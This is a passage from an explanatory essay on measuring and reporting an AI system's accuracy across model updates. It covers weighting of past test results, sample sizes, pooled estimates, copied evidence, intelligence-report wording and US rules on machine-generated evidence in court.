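For the old version, v is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If past changes in accuracy between versions had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, D is 0.033², or about 0.0011. With 400 old answers, n₀D/v is about 9 and the weight is about 0.1. If accuracy never changed, D would be zero and the weight would be 1.

The formula also shows that a very long record adds little. The old answers count as a × n₀ new ones, and this product can never exceed v/D, which is about 44 here. Her 400 old answers count as about 40 new ones, and 4,000 would count as about 43. The limit exists because more old answers measure the old version more exactly but give no more information about how the new version differs from it.

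To estimate D, she needs results from several past updates. The four releases in the earlier invented example scored 88, 93, 91 and 79 percent on 1,000 questions each, so the changes were +5, −2 and −12 points. The square root of their average square is 7.6 points, which gives a weight of about 0.02, so her 400 old answers count as eight. Without the last release, the typical change would be 3.8 points and the weight about 0.08. The result is only a rough guide because, with three past changes, one bad release can cut the weight to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If each release had been tested on 50 questions instead of 1,000, much of the apparent change would be due to chance, and she would have to subtract that part first.

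Chen and Ibrahim's formula is exact for measurements that follow a normal distribution and approximate for right and wrong answers. It also treats versions as varying around a common average, with no trend. Newer versions usually do better on public tests, so the old rate probably slightly underestimates a new version's accuracy on questions like those. On the relevance-grading task that Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab studied, some updates changed accuracy by 15 or 20 points, and a weight based on changes that large would be close to zero.

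A weight is most useful on the day of an update, before any testing. With a weight of 0.1, the analyst's estimate is then 92.9 percent, with an interval from about 84 to 98 percent. The estimate has barely moved from 95 percent, but the interval is wide enough that the error rate could plausibly be three times what it was.

Since nobody knows the right weight, Ibrahim and Chen advise trying several. Their example adds an earlier trial of 823 patients to a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine in 183. When the earlier trial's weight averaged 0.02, the estimated effect of the drug was small and the 95 percent interval easily included no effect. When the weight averaged 0.53, the estimate was three times as large and the interval just excluded no effect. Someone who saw only the second analysis would not have known how much the conclusion depended on the earlier trial. *The Power Prior*, a later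 review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, recommends including 0 and 1 among the weights, as the table above does.

A grader could also estimate the weight from the data, but Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove that in a common class of models such a weight can shrink to zero as data accumulate. A grader who chooses the weight herself should write it down before she tests the new version, so that she can't pick whichever weight gives the better grade. She should also report the results for weights of 0 and 1 alongside the result for her own.

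Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues give each old dataset its own weight. The grader can do the same with the parts of an old record, multiplying each part's counts by its weight before adding them up. The analyst might count the previous version's answers at 0.1 and those of the version before that at 0.03. Answers from the current version under another office's prompt might count at 0.3, if tests of both prompts had shown only small differences.

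### How many questions to ask

The size of a test depends on what the office wants to find out. If it wants to show that errors are rare, it can look for the highest error rate e that would still produce a spotless result 5 percent of the time. For 300 answers without an error,

(1 − e)^300 = 0.05,

so e is almost exactly 1 percent. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of answers. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers in a row without a mistake, which few offices could check.

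Detecting a fall in accuracy usually takes more answers than people expect. The usual calculation sets the same limits as Kaplan's did, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. If each version answers different questions, and accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed from each is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

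| Fall in accuracy | Checked answers from each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 140 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 93% | about 2,200 |

With 60 answers from each version, the office could reliably detect only a fall of about 17 points.

Putting the same questions to both versions often reduces the number. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, show nothing about which version is better, so only the disagreements count. If the new version loses a share L of the answers and gains a share G, the formula becomes

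N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [L + G − (L − G)²] / (L − G)².

If 8 percent of answers change from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by five points, but about 340 questions put to both versions are enough. If 5 percent changed from right to wrong and none the other way, about 150 would be enough. If the two versions made their errors independently, about 9.5 percent would change from right to wrong and 4.5 percent from wrong to right, and the office would again need 430 questions. The reduction in questions therefore depends on how much the two versions' errors overlap, which the office can estimate from a small trial.

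A smaller difference can be better evidence than a larger one. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, one change to a system raised accuracy by 3.0 points and another by 3.5. Both gains were measured on the same number of questions, but the 3.0-point gain was better evidence because the systems compared in that test disagreed less often.

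Published rankings often rest on too few questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the ten best models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. In four of the nine pairs of adjacent models, the gap was too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Kotawala also warns about taking the sample size for separate samples and reducing it by the correlation between the two models' answers, a shortcut that several common sample-size calculators make easy. In one example, this gave 515 questions when 1,028 were needed.

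The work grows quickly when an office wants a grade for each combination of subject and form of question. Twenty combinations at 430 answers each make 8,600 answers to check for every version. At five minutes per check, that takes more than 700 hours. Later versions take less work if the office can reuse the questions and needs to update only the answers that have changed.

Even 8,600 answers may be too few. If nothing has changed, 20 separate tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual correction divides the 5 percent by 20, which raises the requirement to about 820 answers per cell, or 16,400 in all. Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as they seem significant also causes false alarms. In Kotawala's calculations for MMLU-Pro, a method that stays valid however often the tester checks needed a little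 over twice as many questions.

### Borrowing strength between cells

Partial pooling offers a cheaper way to grade many cells. The grader estimates each cell's accuracy as a compromise between its own rate and the average of all the cells, and lets cells with more answers rely more on their own. If the cells' true accuracies have a variance B around the average, and a cell has n answers, each with variance v, then the cell's own rate gets a weight of

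k = B / (B + v/n).

Suppose the overall rate is 90 percent, so v is 0.09, and the cells' true rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so B is 0.0025. The table shows the result for three cells that each scored 80 percent.

| Answers in the cell | Weight on its own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 87.8% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 84.2% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 80.8% |

The first cell's estimate stays near the average because two errors in ten answers could easily be bad luck. The last cell's estimate stays close to its observed error rate of 20% because bad luck is an unlikely explanation for 80 errors in 400 answers.

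Pooling makes the estimate worse when one cell really is different from the others. In the earlier example, the cell with 30 right answers out of 50 would get an estimate of about 73 percent instead of 60, which could be far too high if the model is poor on that subject. The grader should keep the raw rates beside the pooled ones and ask more questions in any cell whose raw rate is far from the others.

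Statisticians usually do this with mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of systems together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI tests for NIST. It distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The analyst needs the second, because she won't need to ask about the ships in her test again. The interval around that estimate is wider, since another set of questions might have been easier or harder. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of the 22 models compared could differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

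The mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they required more assumptions. They also estimated the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. So if an office fills its test with questions its own staff find hard, those questions may not be hard for the AI system.

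### Repeated and copied answers

All these calculations assume independent answers, but repeated answers about the same ship are not independent. Part of the variance comes from differences between questions and part from the system's inconsistency on the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the second part. Suppose the total variance is 0.09, with 0.07 from differences between questions and 0.02 from inconsistency. One answer on each of 100 ships gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Five answers on each of the same ships reduce it to 2.7 points, while one answer on each of 500 ships reduces it to 1.3.

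Different questions can also share a cause of error. If a model has the wrong owner for one ship in a fleet, it may have the wrong owner for the others too. Kotawala corrects for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × c,

where m is the number of questions in each group and c is the correlation between results in the same group. For 300 ships in fleets of five, with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 300 answers count as 100. On MMLU-Pro, one gap of 6.6 points between neighbouring models came largely from a few subjects. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala found that 432 were enough to detect it. After he grouped them by subject, the number rose to 13,621, more than the test contains.

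Copying can also make a single answer look confirmed. Suppose an officer asks the system who owns a ship, gets the name of a company in Piraeus and puts it in a report. A colleague's system later finds the report and gives the same name. The three statements are still only one piece of evidence. Huang and colleagues count each original observation once, no matter how many reports repeat it.

Their formula also shows how much a second statement adds. Suppose a source has been right four times and wrong once, and it answers yes to a question where yes and no seemed equally likely. The probability of yes rises to 71 percent. A copy of that report leaves it at 71 percent. A second, separate observation from the same source raises it to 83 percent, and one from a different source with the same record raises it to 86 percent. The same source adds less because, if it is worse than its short record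 suggests, both of its reports are less reliable. A model that answers again from memory in a new conversation draws on the same training, so its answer is usually closer to a copy than to a separate observation.

Language models also make this mistake. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to judge such evidence, then showed them eight more reports that only repeated what the models had already seen. The models' judgments shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. Extra training on the difference between copies and new observations cut the shift by about 90 percent. However, the models had labels identifying the copies, which an officer often lacks. An office that uses one AI system to confirm another's answer should therefore find out which document each relied on.

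The same care applies to the checks behind a grade. If a shipping database took the owner's name from an AI system, a match with that database does not confirm the name.

### When to test again

A grade needs a list of events that reopen it, and the analyst should write the list when she issues the grade. Hers might include the following:

- The provider announces a new version, or a retirement date for the current one.
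- A monitor raises an alarm about the endpoint.
- Someone changes the system prompt, the search tool or the reasoning setting.
- Officers begin asking about a new subject, or in a new form.
- The facts change in bulk, for example when a register adopts new rules on disclosing owners.
- An officer wants to use the system for a decision in which an error would cost much more than before.
- Routine checks find more errors than the grade predicts.
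- Six months pass without any of these.

The rule about routine checks needs a specific number of errors that triggers a new test. If the office checks 20 randomly chosen answers a week and the grade is 95 percent, it should expect one error a week. With a trigger of four errors, chance alone will prompt a new test slightly less than once a year. With a trigger of five, it will do so about once in seven years, but the office will also be slow to detect a real fall in accuracy. Detection would take about six weeks on average if accuracy fell to 85 percent, and about 23 weeks if it fell to 90 percent. The office therefore also needs the fixed date for retesting, and each full test should include enough questions to detect the smallest fall that would change what its officers do.

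## Using the grade in intelligence reports and in court

The customs analyst has a grade for the new version and the test results behind it, but the people who act on her reports did not run the tests. A minister reading an intelligence summary, or a juror reading a printout, sees one answer and whatever the report adds about its origin. An AI system resembles both a human source and an instrument. Intelligence services have long had ways to describe human sources to such readers, and laboratories have ways to describe instruments.

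### Source or instrument

An office that treats the system as a source grades it on its past answers and adjusts the grade whenever someone checks another real answer. This suits a system that will be asked unforeseen questions, because no laboratory could test a chatbot on every subject an intelligence office might raise, just as no handler could test an informant on everything he might overhear. When the system is updated, the grader can give its old record partial weight instead of starting from nothing.

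A laboratory tests a measuring instrument against known values, and the result covers only a stated model, used in a stated way, over a stated range. A weighbridge certified for lorries of up to 40 tonnes has no certified accuracy at 60, however many lorries it has weighed correctly. If someone replaces its sensor, the old certificate is little evidence of its accuracy until it is tested again. This approach suits a system that anyone can test repeatedly and that has no stake in being believed. It also makes somebody responsible for checking an update before people rely on it. The Germans had no such rule for Garbo's network, and they trusted his invented deputy on the strength of Garbo's record, without a test.

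Applied strictly, the instrument approach would require a new approval for every improvement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this by authorising a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a change without a new application if it fits the plan and passes the plan's tests.

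The customs office could write a similar plan. The office might accept a new snapshot if it makes no more than 21 errors on 300 new questions about ship owners. With 21 errors, the upper 95 percent bound on the error rate would be just below 10 percent. A snapshot with a true error rate of 5 percent would pass about 19 times in 20. The plan would cover only ship owners, so an officer with a question about sanctions would need another test.

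Forensic DNA laboratories face the same problem with software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. The FBI's Quality Assurance Standards require a laboratory to evaluate modified software, decide whether it needs new validation studies or only software testing, and document that decision. A new screen layout might need only a short test, while a new way of modelling the mixture could change the evidence against a defendant.

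Both schemes require someone who knows what has changed and can hold the change back. The customs office often can do neither. Its provider may describe an update in one sentence and then retire the old snapshot, so the office's plan also has to cover what officers do if the new version fails. They might check every answer by hand until another system passes.

The instrument approach works better for a narrow task that an office repeats every day, because the office can practically test the exact configuration. For open-ended questions, it would leave most answers without a grade, so the office has to treat the system more like a source. It can still describe the record as a laboratory would, by stating the version, the conditions and the range of questions.

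### Writing the grade into a report

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for analysis, already requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind their judgments. The factors it lists include accuracy, completeness, the age of the information, possible deception, and the source's access, expertise, motivation and bias. Directive 206 (2015) requires citations and source descriptors, which are short notes on what affects a source's credibility. It also provides for a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

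Most of these factors apply to an AI system with little adjustment. Access means whether the system searched a register or answered from memory, and expertise means its error rate in the subject. Motivation applies less well, although an altered system prompt can slant answers much as a motive would.

Directive 203 also tells analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgment. An AI system's error rate is separate from both. If a system names the wrong owner for one ship in five, an analyst might still be almost certain about a particular ship because its insurer has independently named the same company. The report should therefore give the error rate as a fact about the source and state the analyst's conclusion elsewhere.

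In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute examined how to report intelligence that draws on AI. It recommended standard terms for the uncertainty that AI adds, and a layered presentation that gives senior readers a plain account of the system's limits, with technical detail on request. It also recommended training for analysts and decision-makers and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment. Accreditation treats the system as an instrument, but each report must still be worded for readers who think in terms of sources.

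A poor report line might read:

> A usually reliable AI system reports that the ship belongs to a company in Piraeus (B2).

The reader can't tell which system answered, when, or on what subject it was usually reliable. The 2 may only repeat the B, as often happens with Admiralty codes. A better line, again with invented figures, would be:

> Examplemodel (snapshot of 11 June 2026, with web search and office prompt 7) named a company in Piraeus as the ship's owner on 14 August 2026. We have not confirmed that answer. In July we asked the same configuration who owned each of 200 ships held through shell companies, chosen at random from office requests. It declined to answer for 12 and got 38 of the other 188 wrong (20 percent; 95 percent interval 15 to 27).

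The second line is long for a summary, so the office could print "wrong about one time in five on ships like this; not confirmed" beside the answer and put the rest in a note. The short version must still say what kind of ship the error rate applies to. The product's overall success rate of 92 percent would lead a reader to expect fewer than half as many errors as the system makes on such ships.

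### What a record does for an informant's tip

American courts have had to decide how much weight to give a phrase such as "usually reliable" in an application for a search warrant. A police officer must show a magistrate probable cause to get one, and the main evidence is often a tip from an informant who will not appear in person.

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), officers swore that they had received "reliable information from a credible person" about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't enough. The magistrate needed to know some of the circumstances behind the informant's conclusion and some of the officers' reasons for believing him. In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the FBI called its informant reliable without saying why or explaining how he knew that Spinelli was taking bets by telephone. Agents had seen Spinelli visit a flat with two telephones, but the Court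 thought this too ordinary to make up for the missing explanations.

The two requirements became known as veracity and basis of knowledge. Courts usually required each to be met separately until *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter about a couple who bought drugs in Florida. The writer predicted that the wife would drive the car down and the husband would fly there to bring it back. The writer had no track record and would have received an F under the Admiralty Code. But the police confirmed that the husband flew to Florida and set off north by car the next morning, and the Court upheld the warrant.

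The Court replaced the separate requirements with an overall assessment, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other. Justice William Rehnquist gave the example of an informant known for unusually reliable predictions of certain types of crime in a locality. If such an informant does not fully explain how he knows something in a particular case, that should not rule out his tip. The informant's record covers only certain crimes in one place, and Rehnquist did not suggest that it would support his tips about anything else.

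These cases show what a bare grade lacks, although they concern people and so do not settle how a magistrate should treat an AI system's answer. An officer who writes that "a reliable AI system" identified a smuggler's ship tells the magistrate about as much as the officers in *Aguilar* did. A measured error rate on similar ships would help establish veracity. A link to the register entry that the system used would help establish the basis of knowledge, because the officer could check the entry. A model will also produce an explanation on request, but an explanation that points to nothing anyone can check has no more support than the answer.

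### Expert methods and the gap in the rules

The requirements for expert testimony at trial are stricter than those for a search warrant. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors a judge might consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and its known or potential error rate. An expert's good reputation does not replace this inquiry, so Rule 702 is closer to the instrument approach.

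Courts have begun to apply the same reasoning when an expert relies on AI. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes *Matter of Weber*, a New York case about the management of a trust. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He couldn't remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. In October 2024 the court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or as the expert had used it.

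The result was different in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), in which an engineer asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions about a tool after he had finished his report. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. ChatGPT's track record hardly mattered, since the engineer would have given the same opinion without consulting ChatGPT.

Rule 702 clearly applies in such cases because an expert testifies. It may not apply if a party offers the AI output alone, or through a witness who only operated the program. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The output could then reach the jury with less scrutiny than the same conclusion from a human expert.

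The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, argues that no other rule fills this gap. The authentication rules mainly require proof that the output came from the computer, and the standard of proof is low. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful, but under the case law he cites, the judge has to assume the evidence is true when assessing its usefulness. The Justice Department, however, considers the existing rules adequate. The federal public defenders agree with Capra and say that police witnesses already present the output of tools they can't explain.

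### The progress of proposed Rule 707

In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to a timeline in the National Law Review, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026.

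Of the 59 comments the committee counted, 27 opposed the rule, 27 supported it with changes and three supported it as it stood. Many objected that "machine-generated" could cover emails and dashcam videos, although the draft was limited to output equivalent to an expert opinion. Others feared that the rule would give parties a way to use AI output without paying for an expert, the opposite of what the committee intended.

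On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a narrower draft. It covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof instead of an expert's explanation, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

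The committee did not send this draft out for comment because, Furman reports, it wanted specialists in technology and law to examine it first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any form of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley (2026) wrote in Law360 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Rule 707 is not in force and may never be, but the drafts show how experienced judges and lawyers think about a machine's reliability.

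### What the drafts leave out about updates

Neither the revised rule nor its explanatory note mentions versions or updates, although commenters on the earlier draft had raised both. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer, proposed that courts consider whether a party can identify the model version and the circumstances in which it ran. Robert Thies, another lawyer, gave a longer list that included the version, any settings that affect performance, who ran the system and when, and information about maintenance and updates.

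The revised note includes, almost word for word, the last item on Thies's list: information about what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. It omits his items on versions and updates, and the committee's papers do not explain why. A judge could still consider versions and updates, because the note tells judges to consider whether the system "has been validated in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A lawyer could argue that a test of the March version does not meet this standard when the June version produced the evidence.

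An example in the committee's papers shows why similarity needs a close look. A program that seemed to tell huskies from wolves was detecting snow, which usually appeared behind the huskies. It would have built up a good record on such photographs, but that record would have been no guide to how it would classify a husky on grass. The program's users could not have known this from the number of correct answers.

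The Justice Department raised a concern that makes the missing version more serious. A ruling on a human expert mostly concerns that expert's opinion in one case, whereas a ruling under Rule 707 would probably concern the tool. The department worried that parties would fight strategically over these rulings because each could affect later cases. Courts might then keep applying a favourable ruling to a product with the same name after its model had been replaced several times. Judges could limit the problem by naming the version, configuration and type of question in each ruling.

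Updates also complicate attempts to challenge the evidence at trial. The note suggests that an opponent might discredit an AI conclusion with the system's earlier inconsistent output, as lawyers do with a witness's earlier statements. But if a model answered differently in March and June, the answers may have come from different versions. Even the same version may give different answers by chance. The New York City Bar Association asked the committee whether courts would treat such variation as inherently unreliable. A single contradictory answer is weak evidence either way. An opponent would do better to put the question to the same configuration 50 times and report how often the answer changed.

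Furman's report says that an AI process can't be cross-examined, which is one reason for the committee's caution. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first proposed the rule, points out that many systems can now answer questions. But if the provider has retired the snapshot by the time of the trial, the lawyer will be questioning a successor that didn't generate the evidence. The office that produced the evidence should therefore save the full exchange and, while the snapshot is still available, run the repeat tests that an opponent is likely to ask for.

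*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from Lawyers for Civil Justice, raises the related concern that AI evidence may satisfy the judge and still be impossible to test properly in front of a jury if no expert is there to answer questions about it. The revised note proposes warning jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier draft would also have warned them not to assume it is unreliable, but the revision dropped those words. Neither version gives the jury an error rate from which to judge how much doubt is reasonable.

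### How readers respond to a printed grade

The captains in Samet's study disagreed widely about what verbal grades meant. An error rate such as "wrong one time in five" leaves less to interpretation, but readers still have to believe it and act on it.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested how people respond to such figures in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. The researchers told different groups different things about the model's accuracy. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what they observed.

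Readers of intelligence often aren't told which reports turned out to be wrong. For a minister in that position, the printed figure may be the only information she has about accuracy. An outdated figure could then do more harm in her office than in the analyst's, where officers see some of the errors. The analyst can reduce this risk by telling the people who received the original answers which ones proved right and which proved wrong.

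An update can also harm users who have learned a system's habits well. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people decide when to accept an AI system's recommendation, and over repeated rounds the people learned where it tended to make mistakes. When the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one that made errors in new places, the people and the AI together could do worse than before.

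To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the score is 94.4 percent, and the other 5.6 percent are the negative flips. An office could include this score and examples of the questions that flipped in its update notice, because a higher accuracy figure alone would encourage officers to carry on as before.

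These experiments are old and used simple prediction systems, so the effects may be larger or smaller for people who use a current language model. They still give reason to doubt that readers will adjust by themselves when a version number changes in a footnote. The analyst should withdraw the old grade on the day of the update and say so beside the next answer. Until she has tested the new version, her note could read, "This is a new version and has not yet been tested on ships like this. The previous version was wrong about one time in five."
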